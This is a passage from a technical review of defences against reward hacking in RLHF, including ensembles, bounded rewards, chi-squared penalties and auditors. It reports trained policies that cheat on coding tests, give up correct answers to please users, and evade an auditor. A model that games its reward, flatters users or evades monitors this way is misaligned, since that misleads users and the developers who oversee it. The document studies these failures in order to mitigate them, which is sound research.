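Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each and used them to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent over the average single model, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of the training labels were flipped. With flipped labels, the gold reward eventually fell when responses were chosen by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were chosen by either of the two cautious rules.

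In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With flipped labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times during training when the reward was their mean score, but only by about 20 per cent when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses on which the models disagreed.

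This test could not include a bias shared by human raters, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the true objective. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave different responses the top score more than half the time.

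That diversity improved the ensembles. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, the response selected using a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat an ordinary response from the same policy 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90 per cent. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Taking the mean score worked about as well as more cautious rules, though taking the minimum was generally worse.

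None of the ensembles prevented the errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to about 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length, with about twice as much copied from the original. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and every reward model extended these preferences far beyond its training examples.

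Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found similar limits with newer models. They also tested an *auditor*, a network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The policy then earns

$$U\times A^{\gamma},$$

where γ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

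| Measure | Before training | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Averaged reward models | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user disagrees | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 40.6 | 18.4 |
| Solves new coding problems | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 38.4 |

Averaging removed about half of the increase in giving way to users and under a third of the increase in cheating. The auditor did better because it learned from examples of exploitation. Beigi and colleagues trained a second policy to find high-scoring responses that the auditor would miss. They also checked the auditor's examples of good responses against a more accurate measure for each task, so the method requires such a measure. A language model judged the cheating.

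Multiplying by A also assumes that rewards are positive. With γ = 1, a suspect response with a reward of −2 and A = 0.1 gets −0.2, which is higher than the −2 an honest response would keep. Since reward model scores have no natural zero, a developer would have to shift them above zero first.

### Averaging the models' weights

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation because their members share most of their network. In one comparison it cites, giving each member its own small set of added weights protected better against reward hacking than giving each only its own output layer.

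Another option is to average the weights of several reward models and run the single network that results:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i .$$

Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024. If the models' weights are close together, the merged network's score is approximately the mean of the original models' scores. *UMM-RM* credits the method with more reliable scores on unfamiliar responses. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages policies instead of reward models, attributes part of its results to lower variance.

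A merged network gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The networks normally have to start from the same pretrained model, which rules out the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. If every network has learned to give lists higher scores, the merged one will too.

### Bounded rewards

An upper limit on the reward restricts what any single error can earn. The method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares a response's score r with the scores of M reference responses to the same prompt:

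$$U=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a rater would prefer the new response to that reference response. Using several references limits the effect of an unusual reference. If one of ten has an extremely high score, it lowers the reward by at most 0.1.

With a single reference score of 0, the rewards are:

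| Score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded reward | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

A policy that triggers a 100-point fault in 1 per cent of its responses raises its average raw score by 1. If its other responses score 0, its average bounded reward rises by at most 0.005.

A bound also helps when the fault appears within a GRPO group. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 100. With raw scores, the first three have advantages of −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55, so training hardly distinguishes between them. With bounded rewards, their advantages are −1.57, −0.10 and 0.60. The faulty response's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.07 but is still the highest.

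The drawback of bounding the reward is a weak incentive to improve good responses. Raising a score from 4 to 6 adds only 0.015 to the reward, compared with 0.38 for raising it from 0 to 2. The bound can also change which policy is best. A policy that scores 6 in 60 per cent of cases and −1 in the rest has a higher average score than one that always scores 2, but a lower average reward (0.71 compared with 0.88).

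Smaller errors keep most of their effect. A bonus of 1 point for a stock phrase raises the reward of an average response from 0.50 to 0.73, and the policy can get this increase on every prompt. A bound therefore helps against rare, extreme errors but not against moderate ones that recur.

### Penalties based on correlation

The next approach assumes that the developer knows how closely the measured reward tracks the true objective on the reference policy's responses. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls a measured reward an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 under the reference policy. In the running example, r is 0.89. The definition does not limit the error on responses that the reference policy never gives.

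Knowing r gives a lower bound on how much the true value changes in training. Let u and v be the measured and true rewards, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then splits into two parts,

$$v=r\,u+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;w,$$

where w is whatever the measured reward misses. It also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with u. Training raises u, but w may fall. How far it can fall depends on how far the policy has moved, as measured by the *chi-squared divergence*:

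$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Raising u uses up part of this movement, and only the rest can lower w. The result is the bound that Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]\;\ge\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]^2}.$$

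Their method, max-min optimisation, trains the policy to maximise the right-hand side, which is equivalent to maximising the true reward in the worst case the correlation allows. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, ORPO, subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the measured reward, so it also penalises the movement that raised u.

For best-of-n sampling in the running example, the guaranteed gain in true value is far below the gain when errors are independent:

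| Responses n | Gain with independent errors | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 3.16 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 4.49 | −1.38 |

A developer who wants the best guarantee should therefore stop at about eight responses.

Like the Rényi divergence, the chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to large increases in the frequency of rare responses. If a policy raises the frequency of one response from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the KL divergence is only 0.06, while χ² is about 10. This sensitivity closes the loophole that heavy-tailed errors open in a KL penalty, but it makes the guarantee hard to use over long training runs. Because χ² is at least e^KL − 1, the guaranteed gain for a normally distributed measured reward with r = 0.89 is negative at any KL divergence above about 3.6. Coste and colleagues' plots of reinforcement learning runs extend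 to a KL divergence of 150.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated control tasks and one language model task, in which a small model supplied the measured reward and an 8-billion-parameter model the true one. The table gives the true reward, in standard deviations above that of the reference policy:

| Task | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 |
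| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 |

Max-min did better than ORPO on two tasks and worse on three, but it never ended below the reference policy, whereas ORPO did on the pandemic task. Max-min was also much better in the worst case, which is what it optimises. The comparison of true rewards gives ORPO an advantage, because its penalty strength was chosen using the true reward, which a developer would not have. In the language model task, an ensemble raised the unscaled true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO.

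Results depended heavily on the assumed r. On the tomato task, the reference policy's unscaled true reward was 5.96. Max-min reached 6.65 to 8.24 with r between 0.2 and 0.6, but no more than 1.02 when r was 0.1 or at least 0.7. The guarantee doesn't hold if r is set too high, but setting it too low should be safe because a policy that stays at the reference earns zero on the max-min objective. The failure at 0.1 therefore probably reflects imperfect training. In these tasks another network estimates how often the two policies take each action, and its errors affect the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r if its value is unknown. An audit of the reference policy's responses could provide an estimate.

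Further assumptions about the true reward can make the method less pessimistic. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown, non-negative weights. On the pandemic task, it raised the true reward to 3.7 standard deviations above the reference. The worst-case weights show which features the policy is most likely to neglect. But this version's advantage shrank when the evaluation included features missing from training.

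### Discounting uncertain values

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement between models with disagreement between raters. The method, UARD, scores each action by

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda_u(\alpha\,\sigma_m+\beta_h\,\sigma_h)},$$

where μ is the average value that several networks predict, σ_m is the standard deviation of their predictions and σ_h is the standard deviation of the raters' rewards. The other symbols are constants that set the strength of the discount.

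With λ_u = 5 and α = β_h = 0.5, an action with μ = 8, σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 2 gets a score of 0.94. One with μ = 5 and both standard deviations at 0.1 gets 3.33, so the agent chooses it despite its lower predicted value. The rule goes wrong when predicted values are negative. If they are −8 and −5, with the same standard deviations, the scores are −0.94 and −3.33, and the agent prefers the first action, which is more uncertain and probably worse.

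The method assumes that the reward error is small wherever both kinds of disagreement are small. A bias shared by all the networks and raters violates this assumption.

Singha tested UARD mainly in grid worlds of 36 to 100 squares, where some squares gave a tempting reward but were traps. On the largest grid, the UARD agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6 per cent fewer than the standard agent's 4,290. On the smallest grid, UARD cut visits from about 16 to nearly zero. Using only disagreement between networks cut them to 4, and using only disagreement between raters cut them to 9.

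These results provide little evidence about real raters. The three raters were simulated, and Singha designed them to disagree about the traps, so σ_h was high on exactly the squares the agent had to avoid. Avoiding traps also did not guarantee that the agent completed the task. On the smallest grid, its average true return was −4.0, better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still negative. Singha also tested two simulated walking robots, but the evidence for hacking there was mostly that the other agents earned unusually high returns.

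### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer may write a reward that works in every situation they tested and then fails in one they never thought of. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward U as evidence about what the designer wants. The assumption is that the designer chose U because it produced good behaviour in the test environment:

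$$P(V\mid U)\;\propto\;P(V)\,P(U\mid V),\qquad P(U\mid V)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_U}[V]\big).$$

Here π_U is the policy that U produces in the test environment, and κ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Anything that never appeared in the test environment leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent remains uncertain about it. In the paper's example, the designer thinks only of grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava.

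Suppose crossing an unfamiliar patch could be worth +10, 0 or −10, each equally likely. The direct route crosses one patch and has a reward of −2 plus whatever the patch is worth, while a detour that avoids the patch has a reward of −6. The direct route is worth −2 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward takes it. A robot that maximises worst-case reward takes the detour, because the direct route could be worth −12. Inferring that the patch's value is uncertain therefore doesn't make a robot avoid it unless the decision rule is also cautious.

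A cautious robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful, and in this example each detour lowers its total reward by 4. The method also cannot correct a reward that was already wrong in the test environment. For example, a leaky test suite rewards wrong programs even on the tasks its designer used, so treating those rewards as evidence of good behaviour would repeat the mistake.

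### Choosing at random among good options

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent can do if its reward signal may be corrupt. They first proved a *no-free-lunch* result, which shows that without assumptions about the corruption, any policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

An example with two options shows why. Suppose A shows a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If any reward may be corrupt, the true rewards could just as well be 0 for A and 1 for B. Choosing either option risks losing 1, while tossing a coin loses 0.5 on average either way.

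Extra sources of reward information can help, because if at most q of 2q + 1 independent sources are corrupt, the majority is always right. When there are no extra sources, Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing at random among options whose reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest.

Suppose there are 1,000 options with rewards between 0 and 1. Ten are corrupt, with a measured reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The other 990 are measured correctly, and their rewards are spread evenly from just above 0 to just below 1. An agent that picks the highest measured reward always picks a corrupt option and gets nothing. An agent that picks at random among options measured above 0.9 has about 99 uncorrupted options and 10 corrupt ones to choose from, so its true reward is 0.86 on average.

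In simple settings like this, with at most q corrupt options out of N and enough options above the threshold, a threshold of 1 − √(q/N) guarantees an average of at least

$$\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

This is 0.81 with ten corrupt options. With 100 it falls to 0.47, so the method works best when corruption is rare.

A developer can do something similar with a language model by choosing at random from the top tenth of the reference policy's responses. No response then becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so a flaw in 0.1 per cent of responses can appear in at most 1 per cent of those chosen. In the running example, the average true value would be 3.14, almost the same as for best-of-16. A stock phrase that appears in 5 per cent of the reference policy's responses could still reach 50 per cent.

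### Matching the design to the error

An audit helps to narrow the choice. The table also includes the corrections for known error rates and the shrinkage described earlier.

| Kind of error | Design to try | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled and random | More readings; a correction if the error rates are known | Repeated scores or an audit | Errors that return with the same response |
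| Persistent, without a pattern | Shrinkage or a larger KL penalty | Reliability among responses to one prompt | Errors that similar responses share |
| Different in each reward model | Averaged scores or weights; a penalty on disagreement between scores | Several reward models, preferably with different pretraining for scores | Biases that all the models share |
| Shared by all reward models | Better training data, or an auditor trained on known exploits | A more accurate measure | Exploits unlike the known ones |
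| Rare and very large | Bounded reward | A suitable reference score | Moderate errors that a policy can repeat |
| Unknown outside the reference policy's usual responses | Chi-squared penalty | The correlation r under the reference policy | Long training runs, or an r set too high |
| Marked by disagreement between raters | Discounting by uncertainty | Several ratings per response and positive values | Errors on which raters agree |
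| A situation the designer never considered | Inverse reward design with a cautious decision rule | A reward that worked in testing | Rewards that were already wrong in testing |
| A few corrupt scores at the top | Random choice among high-scoring responses | A limit on how common corruption is | Corruption that is common among high scores |
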